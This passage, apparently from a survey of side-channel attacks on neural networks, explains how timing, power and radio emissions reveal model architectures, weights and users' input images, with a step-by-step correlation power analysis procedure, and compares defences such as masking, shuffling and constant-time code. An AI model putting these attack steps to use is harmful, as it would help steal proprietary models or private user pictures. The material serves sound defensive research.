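Enclaves are meant to protect against an attacker who controls the operating system. Park and colleagues follow what they call the standard SGX threat model, in which the attacker may control the operating system or the hypervisor, the software that runs a cloud provider's virtual machines. Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security, Fall To Physical Attacks*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, likewise describes enclaves as protection against attackers who have compromised a server in a data centre. It reports two attacks, Battering RAM and Wiretap, that broke Intel's and AMD's enclaves with hardware inserted into the machine. DNN Latency Sequencing needs no such hardware, so it is among the attacks that enclaves are meant to withstand.

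The enclave's maker does not necessarily close every side channel by default. *AEX-Notify* (Constable, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence against single-stepping that Intel employees helped design. The defence lets an enclave respond to interrupts before it continues, but it needs a new processor instruction and suitable software inside the enclave. Intel's development kit includes that software, while Park and colleagues found that most other popular kits did not. The protection therefore depends partly on the developer who puts the network in the enclave.

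Park and colleagues recommend AEX-Notify as a defense against their attack, DNN Latency Sequencing. *AEX-NStep* (Dutly, Groschupp et al., 2025) has since shown that AEX-Notify does not fully prevent attackers from estimating how many instructions an enclave has run. DNN Latency Sequencing also needs the time of each instruction, so this result does not show whether the attack would still work against AEX-Notify. Researchers have also demonstrated single-stepping on AMD's SEV, ARM's TrustZone and Intel's newer TDX. Park and colleagues expect their method to work on these systems too, but tested it only on SGX.

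## What do power draw and radio emissions give away?

An enclave keeps other software away from a network, but the chip still draws current as it computes, and changing currents give off radio waves. Much of the variation in power draw comes from bits switching between 0 and 1. A trace of either signal therefore depends on both the operation the chip is performing and the numbers it is processing. Different operations often produce visibly different patterns, which reveal the architecture. The numbers have a much smaller effect, so an attacker who wants the weights usually has to combine many traces to detect it.

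### Layers in a trace

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recorded the emissions of a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer for devices such as cameras and robots, while it ran a network with two convolutional layers. The layers appear as separate blocks in the raw trace because the software starts a new function on the graphics processor for each one. Within each layer, the trace shows the processor setting up its registers, which hold the numbers it is working on, then multiplying and adding, and finally applying the bias and ReLU. Between these stages, the signal drops almost to zero while the parallel parts of the program wait for one another.

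In *CSI NN* (2019), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues presented one of the first attacks to use such traces against neural networks. They read the architecture directly from a microcontroller's trace and recovered weights with a statistical method described below. The most complex target in *CSI NN* was a perceptron with four hidden layers of 200 units each, according to *A Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Non-Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* by Coqueret, Sentieys and colleagues (2024).

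A microcontroller performs one operation at a time, which makes its traces easy to read. TPUXtract, an attack by Kurian and colleagues (2025), extended architecture extraction to Google's Edge TPU, a commercial accelerator that performs many operations at once. The attacker recovers the network layer by layer, comparing the target's emissions with those of candidate layers and keeping the best match. Because the candidates are single layers, the attack works on architectures the attacker has never seen. Kurian and colleagues report 99.91% accuracy for the layers' types and settings, but they did not recover the weights.

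### An architecture from the next room

These attacks need a probe close to the chip. ModelSpy, the attack that Xiao, Feng and colleagues, in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, presented at the 2026 NDSS security conference, uses an antenna several metres away. Parts of a graphics card, such as its memory clock, constantly emit radio signals. As the network reads and writes memory, it changes the strength of these signals, much as sound changes the strength of an AM radio broadcast:

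received signal = steady carrier × network's activity

The antenna and receiver fit in a 20-litre backpack. After removing noise, the attacker keeps 10,000 samples per second. An average run in the tests lasted 0.12 seconds, so a recording of the whole network has about 1,200 samples. A BarraCUDA trace has 400,000 for the first layer alone. The coarser recording can show where one layer ends and the next begins, but it has too few samples to distinguish the individual multiplications that would reveal weights.

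The attacker trains a neural network to label each sample with a type of layer and then estimate settings such as the kernel size. Labelling radio recordings for training is laborious, so Xiao and colleagues trained theirs mainly on records of memory activity, which software can collect and label automatically. Memory activity rises and falls in step with the radio signal. They used memory records from 2,300 architectures and radio recordings from 260 more, then tested the attack on another 260.

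With the antenna one metre away, ModelSpy labelled an average of 97.6% of samples correctly across five Nvidia cards, the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti. It estimated 94.0% of layer settings correctly. The samples are moments in the recording rather than layers, so a long convolution affects the first figure much more than a brief addition does. Xiao and colleagues also counted how many layers they would have to insert, delete or replace to correct each reconstruction. The average was 14% of the true number of layers, with 8% for variants of VGG and 20% for ResNet-101, so an attacker would still have many errors to correct on a deep network.

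They tested distance and walls with one card, the RTX 3060 Ti, and 100 architectures:

| Condition | Samples labelled correctly | Layer settings correct |
|---|---|---|
| No wall | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Wooden wall | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Glass wall | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| 5 metres | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| 7 metres | 42.3% | Not stated |

Xiao and colleagues report a working range of 6 metres. They also mention a preliminary test with a parabolic antenna at more than 10 metres, but give no accuracy for it.

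The attacker's preparation affects accuracy more than a wall does. When the attacker trained on one card and attacked another of the same generation, the attack labeled between 82% and 95% of samples correctly, but across generations the average fell to 70.5%. Accuracy was 66.9% when the attacker trained on networks running in PyTorch and attacked one running in TensorFlow, and adding TensorFlow examples to the training set raised it to 95.0%. The test conditions also helped the attacker, because each run processed a batch of 64 to 784 pictures, which makes every layer run longer. A camera that classifies one picture at a time would give the attacker far fewer samples per layer.

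Even an imperfect reconstruction of a network's architecture can be useful for other attacks. Xiao and colleagues trained surrogate models with the reconstructed architectures and used them to make adversarial examples against the original networks. The success rates were within four percentage points of those for surrogates with the exact architecture.

### Testing guesses about one weight

Attackers usually recover weights with correlation power analysis, or with the same method applied to radio emissions. Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight by a known input and writes the product into a register that held zero. Each 1 in the binary product switches on one bit, so the power draw should rise with the number of 1s, which cryptographers call the Hamming weight.

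In this example, the attacker submits four inputs, measures the power in arbitrary units and tests three guesses:

| Input | Measured power | 1s in the product if the weight is 3 | If it is 5 | If it is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 29 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 25 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 13 | 20 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Correlation with measured power | | −0.35 | 0.99 | −0.61 |

If an attacker guesses that a weight is 5, the input 13 should give 65, or 1000001 in binary, which contains two 1s. The attacker counts the 1s for many inputs and checks how well the counts correlate with the chip's measured power draw or radio emissions. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is high when two lists of numbers rise and fall together. The attacker keeps 5 if it gives a higher correlation than the other guesses. On a real chip, other activity hides most of this relationship, and the correct guess may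 stand out only after thousands or millions of recordings, called traces.

A weight of 10 would fit the measurements just as well as 5, because doubling a binary number shifts its digits without changing how many are 1s. This problem mainly affects the first weight in a sum. A convolution adds up its products one after another,

s_j = s_{j−1} + w_j · x_j

where x_j is an input, w_j is the weight that multiplies it and s_j is the partial sum so far. Once s_{j−1} is no longer zero, doubling the weight usually changes the digits of the new sum as well as their position.

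The full attack goes through the weights in order:

1. The attacker runs the network on many known inputs, records a trace for each and finds the moment when the chip writes s_j.
2. For each candidate value of w_j, the attacker calculates what s_j would be for every input.
3. The attacker predicts the power from the number of 1s in s_j, or from the number of bits that flip when s_j replaces s_{j−1}. If 15 (1111) replaces 5 (0101), two bits flip.
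4. The attacker correlates each candidate's predictions with the measurements and keeps the candidate with the highest correlation.
5. The attacker uses that weight to calculate s_j and moves on to the next one.

Partial sums make the search manageable because the attacker can test one weight at a time. A kernel with 27 weights of 16 bits each has 2⁴³² possible settings, but this approach takes at most 27 × 65,536 guesses, or about 1.8 million. But the attacker needs every earlier weight to test the next. Before attacking the second layer, the attacker must use the recovered first layer to calculate the second layer's inputs.

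### A user's picture in a single trace

An attacker who already knows the weights can reverse the method and test guesses about a pixel's value. The attacker usually gets only one trace of a user's picture, but a convolutional layer uses each pixel many times. With 32 kernels of 3×3, the layer multiplies each colour value away from the picture's edge by 288 weights, so the attacker has up to 288 chances to test a guess in that trace. Batina and colleagues used this kind of repetition in a 2019 conference poster to recover a network's input from a single measurement.

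Wei and colleagues (2018), in *I Know What You See*, recovered input images from the power draw of a convolutional accelerator without knowing the network's weights. The accelerator ran on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. When the kernel passes over blank background, the numbers in the circuit hardly change and the power draw stays low. Power draw rises at the edges of a drawn stroke, so the power trace gives a rough silhouette. For handwritten digits, a classifier recognised up to 89% of the recovered images.

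A silhouette is often enough to identify a digit, but it lacks most of the detail that makes a photograph recognisable. *Leaky Nets* recovered exact photographs from a microcontroller that processed pixel values one at a time. Neither experiment shows that an attacker could recover a photograph from a graphics processor, which performs many multiplications at once.

### Weights from graphics processors

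BarraCUDA was the first attack to recover weights from a graphics processor. The attacker must know the network's architecture and have a second device of the same type, on which they install the same architecture with their own weights. They must also open the target device, remove its heatsink and hold a probe beside the power-supply capacitors.

The attacker uses the second device to find out when each weight affects the signal. They record one set of runs with a weight fixed and another with that weight changing at random, then look for moments when the two sets differ. They also study the processor's machine code to see how it forms the partial sums. In the 16-bit version, each partial sum depends on one new weight, but in the 8-bit version, one instruction sums as many as four products before it writes a result, so the attacker chooses inputs that limit the number of guesses.

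Horvath and colleagues report recovering 16-bit weights from kernels in the first two convolutional layers of EfficientNet, a widely used image classifier. The weights were random rather than trained. Mohammadi and colleagues put the number of traces at around 15 million, and BarraCUDA reports that no weight required more than 20 million. Collecting the traces took 10 days on the Jetson Nano, aligning them took another day or two, and each weight then took six minutes to compute.

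At six minutes per weight, recovering the 864 weights in EfficientNet's first layer would take 3.6 days, and recovering the 9.7 million weights in a VGG-11 network would take about 110 years. The attacker can divide the work among many computers, but the estimate assumes that weights in deeper layers are no harder to recover than those in the first, and later work contradicts that assumption.

In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues attacked Tensor Cores, the units that carry out most matrix multiplications on recent Nvidia processors. BarraCUDA predicts the power draw of a single thread, one of many copies of a program that run in parallel. But 32 threads run together as a group, and in this case they multiply each weight by 16 different inputs at the same time. Kraken adds up the predicted bit flips for all 16 results:

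predicted power = flips in result 1 + flips in result 2 + … + flips in result 16

This turns much of what BarraCUDA treats as noise into signal. Horvath and colleagues recovered all 288 of the 8-bit weights in the first layer of a two-layer convolutional network. They give the average number of traces per weight as both 300,000 and 100,000, but either is far below the millions BarraCUDA needs. Because the network applies the same kernel at many positions in the image, they could also combine three moments from each trace, which reduced the number to about 10,000 for one weight.

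The attacker in Kraken chooses the inputs. Each result depends on four weights, so the attacker sets three of the four inputs to zero and recovers the weight on the fourth. An attacker who couldn't choose the inputs would have to guess all four weights together, which Horvath and colleagues expect to take more traces.

Horvath and colleagues also looked for weights in radio emissions from an RTX 4090 running a language model. With the antenna one metre away behind glass, they gave the attack seven weights and tried to find the eighth among 5,106 candidates. After two million traces, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth in three tests. At a distance where ModelSpy recovers most of an architecture, an attacker can barely detect a single weight. Horvath and colleagues do not consider the attack practical yet.

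### Finding where a sum crosses zero

Coqueret and colleagues use emissions to learn only whether the sum entering each ReLU is positive or negative. They then calculate the weights from the inputs at which the sign changes, instead of guessing them one by one. The attack works even if the ReLU always takes the same time, because the chip still processes different values for positive and negative sums. A clustering program sorts the traces into two groups, so the attacker doesn't need a second device for training.

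The attacker starts with two inputs that put a unit's trace in different groups. The point halfway between them falls in one group or the other, and the attacker uses it to replace the earlier input from that group. Twenty such steps shrink a distance of 1 to about a millionth. At the point they close in on,

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_n x_n + b = 0

Each such point gives one equation. With n suitable points, the attacker can solve for the weights and bias up to a common factor. The next layer's recovered weights compensate for the factor's size, but the attacker still needs its sign, because the wrong sign would switch the unit on when it should be off. Earlier methods could require trying all 2ᵐ combinations of signs for a layer of m units. Coqueret and colleagues need one test per layer, because the two groups of traces mean the same thing for all its units.

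Their main target was a shortened version of MobileNetv1, a convolutional network for small devices, running on a microcontroller. They extracted the whole network, and the copy's predictions matched the original's 88.4% of the time. For a fully connected network with 1.7 million parameters, the match was 93.2%. More than 95% of the adversarial examples made with the copies fooled the originals.

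| Attack | What the attacker recovered | What the attacker already knew or controlled |
|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA | Weights from kernels in two layers of a randomly initialised EfficientNet | Architecture, inputs and an identical device |
| Kraken, close to the chip | All 288 weights in one layer of a two-layer network | Architecture and choice of inputs |
| Kraken, at up to one metre | Rankings for single weights in a language model | Architecture and seven neighbouring weights |
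| Coqueret and colleagues | All layers of a shortened MobileNetv1, approximately | Architecture, ReLU activations and unlimited queries |

### Why a network is harder to extract than a cipher key

BarraCUDA and Kraken stop after one or two layers. Qaiss and colleagues tested whether a longer attack could recover the rest, using a simulation designed to favour the attacker. Each simulated trace gives the exact number of 1s or bit flips for every partial sum, with no noise or timing errors. The attacker knows the architecture but has to recover every weight in order and carry any mistakes forward. The targets were trained networks with 16-bit weights, and the smallest had six convolutional and two fully connected layers.

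| Target | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES, a standard cipher | 1 | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10 |
| Small convolutional network | 8 | About 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million | More than 200,000 |

The comparison understates the difference, because the AES figure is for recovering the exact key, while the network figures are for making a copy that classifies pictures as accurately as the original. Even with 150,000 traces, the attack did not recover every weight of the eight-layer network exactly.

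Depth affected the difficulty of the attack more than the number of weights did. ResNet-18 is similar in size to VGG-11 but deeper, and ten times as many traces as VGG-11 needed were not enough to recover it. The ResNet-18 attempt took about 2,400 hours of GPU time, cost more than $5,000, and failed in the second-to-last layer. Within VGG-11, approximate recovery took 500 traces for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. Qaiss and colleagues describe this growth as exponential.

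One cause is that the data become less varied as they pass through the network. A cipher scrambles its input so that every intermediate value looks random, but a classifier discards differences that do not affect the answer. In deep layers, many inputs to a given weight are the same or zero. Multiplying any weight by zero gives zero, so the trace from a zero input contains no information about the weight.

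Real photographs kept the data more varied than random noise did, which led to fewer errors in most layers. Because a kernel slides across the picture, Qaiss and colleagues could also choose, for each weight, the position where its inputs varied most. With 40,000 traces, this produced an accurate copy of VGG-11, while using one fixed position failed. This choice isn't possible in a fully connected layer, which uses each weight only once per picture.

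The same problem makes networks with random weights poor substitutes for trained ones. When Qaiss and colleagues drew weights between −5 and 5, as in the BarraCUDA experiment, the numbers became too large for the 16-bit format from the fourth convolutional layer on. When they used the usual starting weights for training, the numbers shrank towards zero. In both cases, every recovered weight in the deeper layers was wrong.

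### Rounding errors and approximate copies

The other cause is floating-point rounding. Near 0.5, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.0005 apart, but between 8 and 16 they are about 0.008 apart. If the partial sum is 8 and the next input is 1, a weight of 0.5 gives an exact sum of 8.5, and the neighbouring weight, 0.5005, gives 8.5005. The chip rounds both sums to 8.5, so an attacker cannot tell the two weights apart from any measurement of that sum.

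Such ties between neighbouring values occurred for an average of about 25% of inputs for the first weight in a kernel and about 50% for the second. For later weights, the share approached 100% as the partial sums grew, so the attacker needs more traces to find the few inputs that still distinguish two neighbouring values. In a cipher, by contrast, small differences in the key quickly produce large differences in the output.

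Rounding also explains why an approximate copy is much easier to obtain. The values the attack confuses are often neighbours, so choosing the wrong one barely changes the calculation, and later rounding can remove the error completely. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, more than 80% of partial sums returned to their original values after a few more additions. ReLU also removes errors in sums that stay negative.

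With bit-flip measurements, 5,000 traces were enough to match the eight-layer network's accuracy of 84.45%, while counts of 1s required 20,000. With that many traces, the copies were also about as useful as the original for making adversarial examples.

Some errors can be large. When all of a layer's inputs are zero or positive, reversing the sign of every weight in a kernel barely changes the correlation, so the attacker may recover the weights with the wrong signs. In the final layer, this error makes the copy consistently misclassify one class. The attacker can detect it with a few labelled pictures and correct the signs.

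### Adding realistic noise

Noise quickly removes the advantage of aiming for an approximate copy. Qaiss and colleagues added random noise to each simulated measurement. When the noise's standard deviation equaled 4 bit flips, copying the eight-layer network took about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. At 8 bit flips it took about 400,000, and at 16 even 800,000 were not enough.

To estimate the noise in a real attack, researchers simulated BarraCUDA's experiment and adjusted the noise until the simulated results were similar to the real ones. The best match was a standard deviation of 850 bit flips, although a single 16-bit sum can flip at most 16 bits. They then attacked a trained EfficientNet at that noise level, without correcting the attacker's earlier mistakes. With 12.24 million traces, the attack exactly recovered 33.9% of the first layer's weights but only 1.74% of the second layer's.

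This estimate comes from one experimental setup. Qaiss and colleagues tested only floating-point networks, and they did not test Kraken's method of combining results that use the same weight, which needs far fewer traces. Integer networks, such as Kraken's 8-bit target, do not have the same rounding problem, though their data could still become less varied with depth. Qaiss and colleagues leave integer networks to future work. For floating-point networks, they expect that better equipment and more traces alone will not be enough to recover a full model.

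## Which defences close the side channels, and at what cost?

Some defences remove a leak by making the attacker's measurement independent of the secret, for example by making a program take the same time for every input. Others hide the leak by making the dependence harder to see, for example by adding a random delay. An attacker can often overcome hiding by taking more measurements, but this does not help if the leak has been removed.

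### Activation functions with a fixed running time

Maji and colleagues removed the timing leaks from their own microcontroller programs, mainly with integer arithmetic and a constant-time ReLU. In *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*, Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026) cover five functions: ReLU; sigmoid and tanh, which map any number into a fixed range; and GELU and Swish, which are smoother relatives of ReLU. They tested on an ARM Cortex-M4 processor running at 84 megahertz.

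The method first removes branches. The program makes a comparison and turns the result into a mask, a row of 32 bits that are either all 1 or all 0. It then computes

result = (A AND mask) OR (B AND NOT mask)

where A and B are the bit patterns of the two possible answers. A mask of 1s selects A and a mask of 0s selects B, but the processor runs the same instructions in both cases.

The method also replaces the library routines for curved functions, whose running time depends on the input. It uses a ratio of two polynomials, called a Padé approximation:

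tanh(x) ≈ x · (1 + 5x²/39 + 2x⁴/715 + x⁶/135135) / (1 + 6x²/13 + 10x⁴/429 + 4x⁶/19305)

The tanh approximation uses the same additions, multiplications and single division for every input. Beyond about ±4.97, 1 or −1 is closer to tanh(x) than the approximation is, so the mask selects that constant instead. The program computes the other activation functions from tanh, such as sigmoid, which is ½ + ½ tanh(x/2).

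ReLU, sigmoid and tanh each took 88 cycles for every tested input between −8 and 8. After Tyvodar and colleagues added GELU and Swish, each of the five functions took 108 cycles at every whole number from −500 to 500.

| Function | Average cycles before | Cycles after | Largest reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 9 | 108 | None |
| Sigmoid | 161 | 108 | 0.00005 |
| tanh | 157 | 108 | 0.00009 |
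| GELU | 103 | 108 | 0.0004 |
| Swish | 174 | 108 | 0.0011 |

Testing only whole numbers slightly understates the error. The figure for Swish is the error at 9, but the error is larger just above 8, where the program switches from the approximation to x itself. There it is about 0.0027, which is still tiny compared with an output of 8.

ReLU became 12 times slower, although the ordinary version already took constant time on this processor because the compiler had turned it into a conditional instruction without a branch. The extra 99 cycles therefore hide which function the network uses, not the value it processes. This gives little protection if the attacker can guess that a convolutional network uses ReLU. The slowdown is moderate for a whole layer, however. In the earlier example of a layer with 65,536 outputs and 37.7 million multiplications, the extra cycles add at most 17% to the running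 time if each multiplication takes at least one cycle.

The protection depends on the compiled program as well as the source code. An ordinary conditional expression gave constant timing for ReLU but not for the other functions. Tyvodar and colleagues warn that optimising a whole program at once can also undo the branchless structure, so developers have to check the final machine code.

### Why random delays only slow an attacker down

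Tyvodar and colleagues also tested a defence that adds a random delay to each activation. The delays made ReLU, sigmoid and tanh indistinguishable by eye on a timing plot. The researchers then used a template attack, in which the attacker times each known function 10,000 times, records the average and spread, and finds which of these profiles best fits the times from the target.

With the delays, ReLU took an average of 9.96 microseconds, sigmoid 12.38 and tanh 14.52. The standard deviation was about 4.5 microseconds for each, roughly twice the gap between neighbouring averages, so one measurement reveals little. But the random error in an average of n measurements is

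4.5 / √n microseconds

This is 0.45 microseconds for 100 measurements and 0.10 for 2,000, while the gaps between the functions stay above two microseconds. In the experiment, the correct function stood out after about 2,000 measurements. Doubling the spread of the delays would mean an attacker needs about four times as many measurements, but it would not remove the gaps.

In this test, the delays also raised the average time for ReLU from 0.14 microseconds to almost 10. The constant-time version, which removes the leak instead of hiding it, took 1.05.

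Random delays are more useful for protecting a picture that a user submits only once than for protecting the architecture and weights, which stay the same from run to run.

### Disguising the layers

Constant-time activations hide the values a layer processes but not how many there are. Each activation takes 108 cycles, so 65,536 of them take 7.1 million cycles, and half as many take half as long. Convolution time also still depends on the layer's dimensions. An attacker can therefore still estimate the network's depth and layer sizes.

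A service can hide the total running time by holding every answer until a fixed deadline. The deadline has to be long enough for the slowest network that the owner wants to make indistinguishable from the others. In Duddu and colleagues' tests, giving VGG16 the same response time as VGG19 would have made VGG16 about 27% slower. A fixed deadline does not help against an attacker who can observe individual layers through the cache, memory traffic or radio emissions.

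To mislead that attacker, the owner has to change the layers themselves. Li, He and colleagues (2021), in *NeurObfuscator*, present a tool that rewrites a network so that it computes the same answers in different steps. Four of its changes disguise the sequence of layers:

| Change | How the answer stays the same | Extra time for one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Split a layer in two | Each half computes half the output channels, and the program joins the results | 21–27% |
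| Add a layer that copies its input | A second ReLU leaves the result of the first unchanged | 39–89% |
| Add a layer whose weights are all zero | The program adds its output, which is zero, to the existing values | 70–130% |
| Keep ReLU and normalisation as separate steps | The compiler would otherwise merge them with the convolution | 14–15% |

Other changes disguise the dimensions. The tool can duplicate filters and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate, or pad a 3×3 kernel with zeros so that it looks like a 5×5 one. It can also add zeros to a layer's output, which creates extra memory traffic, or change the sizes of the data blocks that the processor handles. One schedule with altered block sizes greatly increased both running time and memory reads, so the tool cannot choose schedules at random.

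Applying these changes to every layer would slow the network, so the owner limits its running time, and a genetic algorithm repeatedly combines and alters the best sets of changes found so far. For a ResNet-18, the altered network took 2% longer to run. The attacker's predictors recovered a layer sequence that needed 44 insertions, deletions or replacements to match the original, or 2.44 for each layer they were supposed to find. In a separate test, the changes made a layer with 64 input and 128 output channels look like one with 207 and 93, and that layer took 2% longer to run.

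The simulated attacker had accurate measurements of time, memory traffic and cache use, which makes these results more impressive. However, the genetic algorithm's changes were optimised against the same predictors that then measured its success, and those predictors were trained on ordinary random networks. A real attacker could use the publicly available tool to disguise thousands of networks and train a predictor on those. Even an attacker who recovered only the disguised architecture would have one that can compute the same function as the original, though less efficiently.

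### Hiding memory accesses

Oblivious memory access hides which addresses a program uses. The simplest version reads all of memory for every request, so a request for one block looks the same as a request for any other. A more efficient design arranges the blocks in a tree. For each request, the processor reads every block on one path through the tree, assigns the requested block to a new random path, and then rewrites the path it read. With 21 levels and four blocks at each level of the path, one request takes 84 reads and 84 writes.

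This would prevent an attacker from using Hua, Zhang and Suh's method of matching a layer's writes with the next layer's reads. The attacker could still see the total amount of traffic unless the program also made dummy requests. Li and colleagues object that such hardware changes greatly reduce performance and don't help devices already in use.

Some defences against an attacker who shares only the cache have lower overhead. Mohammadi and colleagues describe cache partitioning, which gives each program its own part of the cache. This stops the attacker from displacing the target's data, as Prime+Probe requires, but leaves each program with less cache. Other designs keep changing where each address goes in the cache, or add decoy accesses. Flush+Reload depends on shared memory, so giving the target its own copy of the library also prevents it.

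A system can also watch for the unusual cache misses that such attacks cause, but this can produce false alarms. According to Li and colleagues, one detector for spy programs on graphics processors had too high a false-positive rate to be practical.

### Splitting values into random shares

Masking protects against power and radio measurements by making the numbers inside the chip unpredictable. In one version, the chip draws a random number r for each input a and processes two shares, r and a − r. Suppose a pixel has the value 200, the secret weight is 3 and r is 73. The shares are 73 and 127, and

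3 × 73 + 3 × 127 = 219 + 381 = 600 = 3 × 200

On the next run, r might be 150, which would give products of 450 and 150 that still add up to 600. An attacker who knows the pixel but not r cannot predict either product, so correlation power analysis on a single product fails.

ReLU is harder to mask because the chip cannot apply it to each share separately. For example, shares of 5 and −8 represent −3, so ReLU should give 0, but applying it to each share gives 5 and 0, which add up to 5. A masked chip therefore needs a special circuit to find the sign of the sum without combining the shares.

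In *MaskedNet*, Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2019) presented the first masked hardware for a neural network, a fully connected network for handwritten digits on an FPGA, with weights of +1 and −1. They found that masking leaks more easily in neural networks than in ciphers. A cipher's arithmetic usually wraps around, so in 8 bits 200 − 250 gives 206, not −50. A neural network needs the true difference, and its sign reveals something about the input. If a is the pixel value and r is the random mask, a − r is positive about 75% of the time for pixel values above 128, but only about 25% of the time for values below 128. They computed the sign with circuits designed to draw nearly constant power, but a test could still detect the leak after about 40,000 traces.

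With the random numbers turned off, the researchers' attack needed only 200 traces. With them on, it failed even with 100,000. However, a second-order attack, which uses the spread of the measurements instead of their average, succeeded with about 3,700. A single secret bit shows why. The chip can represent 0 by two equal random bits and 1 by two different ones. If it processes both shares at once and its power draw equals the number of 1s, the measurements are:

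| Secret bit | Possible shares | Power | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0, or 1 and 1 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | Always 1 | 1 | 0 |

The averages are identical but the variances differ. The design was meant to resist only attacks on averages. Splitting each value into more shares would make the attacker combine more measurements, but it would also make the circuit larger.

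Masking multiplied the time per image by 2.3, from 3,192 cycles to 7,248, and the number of lookup tables, the FPGA's basic logic units, by 2.7. The paper's abstract gives 2.8 times for latency and 2.3 for area, possibly because the two were swapped. *BoMaNet* (2020), by the same researchers, masks every operation by breaking additions into simple logic steps. It adds only 3.5% to the latency but takes up 5.9 times the area.

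### Changing the weights or their order

The owner of a finished chip cannot add masking circuits to it, but *No TPU Left Behind* describes a defence for Google's Edge TPU that changes only the model. The owner trains several versions of each layer that give nearly the same accuracy, with an extra term in the loss that pushes their weights apart. For each picture, the program picks one version of each layer at random. With two versions of each of six layers, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible networks.

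The Edge TPU requires fixed weights for convolutions, so it cannot simply load the chosen version. Instead it runs every version of the convolution in random order, multiplies the chosen output by 1 and the others by 0, and adds them up. This makes the defence slow:

| Network | Versions | Accuracy before and after | Inference time before and after | Increase in model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
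| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 2, in all layers | 72.4%, 71.9% | 2.2 ms, 5.7 ms | 106% |
| EfficientNet, ImageNet | 3, in the first two layers | 87.4%, 87.1% | 19.5 ms, 62.0 ms | 4% |

The researchers measured leakage with a t-score, which compares the average emissions for two sets of inputs. In EfficientNet, the defence reduced the highest score by 71% in the first layer and 49% in the second. The score grows with the square root of the number of traces, so a patient attacker could reach the original scores by collecting about 12 times as many traces for the first layer and 4 times as many for the second. The scores measure leakage in general, not how many weights an attacker could recover.

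Shuffling randomises the order of a layer's multiplications, which changes their sum only through rounding. If a unit has 784 inputs, a given weight is in use at a particular moment in only one run in 784, on average. The correlation at that moment falls by about the same factor, so the attacker needs about 784², or 615,000, times as many traces. Shuffling works only if the chip performs the multiplications one after another, so it does not suit graphics processors or TPUs.

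In *Beyond TVLA*, Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026) partly broke a shuffled implementation of one such unit on a microcontroller. They multiplied power measurements taken near the start and end of the computation. With up to 50,000 traces, this recovered the exponent of one weight, which places the weight's magnitude between 0.0625 and 0.125. The late measurement may have helped because the final sum includes the weight's product whatever order the products are added in.

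This is a narrow break, since the attack did not recover the weight's sign or exact value. The attacker also assumed that the weight was between −0.5 and 0.5, which leaves only 14 possible exponents, and kept the other 783 inputs fixed. The attack still needed far fewer traces than the simple estimate, because it did not have to find the one moment when the chip used the weight.

### Blocking or drowning out the signal

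Metal enclosures and absorbing materials reduce the radio waves that escape from a device, and filters smooth its power draw. Mohammadi and colleagues note that these measures barely slow the computation but add cost and bulk. They work best against a distant attacker. Someone who owns the device can remove the enclosure, as the BarraCUDA attack began by removing the heatsink.

Xiao and colleagues, whose ModelSpy attack works through walls, propose two countermeasures. The first is to jam the signal with radio noise. A Wi-Fi access point near the graphics card reduced the attack's accuracy, but the card's emissions spread across 5 to 6 gigahertz, so jamming them all could disrupt Wi-Fi. The second is to run other networks on the card at the same time to mask the real one's emissions. Xiao and colleagues expect this to slow inference considerably.

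Both measures hide the signal without removing it. If the interference changes each time the same network runs, an attacker may be able to average some of it out over repeated runs.

### What enclaves and encryption cover

An enclave keeps other software from reading the weights and the user's picture directly, and memory encryption protects them from someone who reads the memory chips or the wires leading to them. Timing and memory addresses can still reveal the architecture, as the attacks by Park and colleagues and by Hua, Zhang and Suh showed.

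Encryption also does not protect weights during computation, because the chip has to decrypt a weight before multiplying by it, and the multiplication affects the power draw just as it would without encryption. *No TPU Left Behind* cites an attack that recovered a model from an AMD-Xilinx accelerator with an encrypted design. Enclaves and encryption do not limit what the network's answers reveal either, so model inversion still works on a protected model.

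The table compares the defences against the different channels. "Not reported" means that the study of the defence gives no successful attack on it.

| Defence | Leak addressed | Cost | Known break or remaining leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-time activations (Tyvodar and colleagues) | Values and function types, through timing | ReLU 12 times slower; sigmoid, tanh and Swish faster | Break not reported; layer sizes and power draw still leak |
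| Random delays | Function types, through timing | ReLU about 70 times slower | Template attack with about 2,000 measurements |
| Fixed response time | Total running time | Every network as slow as the slowest | Anyone who can observe separate layers |
| Disguised layers (Li and colleagues) | Architecture, through time, memory and cache | 2% more time for ResNet-18 | Break not reported; attackers could train on disguised networks |
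| Oblivious memory access | Memory addresses | 84 reads and 84 writes per request in the example | Total traffic still visible |
| Masking (Dubey and colleagues) | Weights, through power | 2.3 times the cycles, 2.7 times the lookup tables | Second-order attack with about 3,700 traces |
| Random weight versions (*No TPU Left Behind*) | Weights, through emissions | 2.6 to 3.2 times the inference time for convolutional networks | Reduced leakage remains, especially in the first layer |
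| Shuffling | Weights, through power | Extra time and power | Exponent of one weight, with up to 50,000 traces |
| Shielding | Emissions and power | Extra materials and space | An attacker who can open the device |
| Enclave or encrypted memory | Direct reading of stored data | Needs suitable hardware | Timing, addresses, power and emissions can still leak |

### Testing for leaks

Owners can test a device for leakage without attempting a full attack. The standard method is Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA). The tester records one set of traces with a fixed input and another with random inputs, then compares them at each moment with the t-statistic that Shukla and colleagues used for running times:

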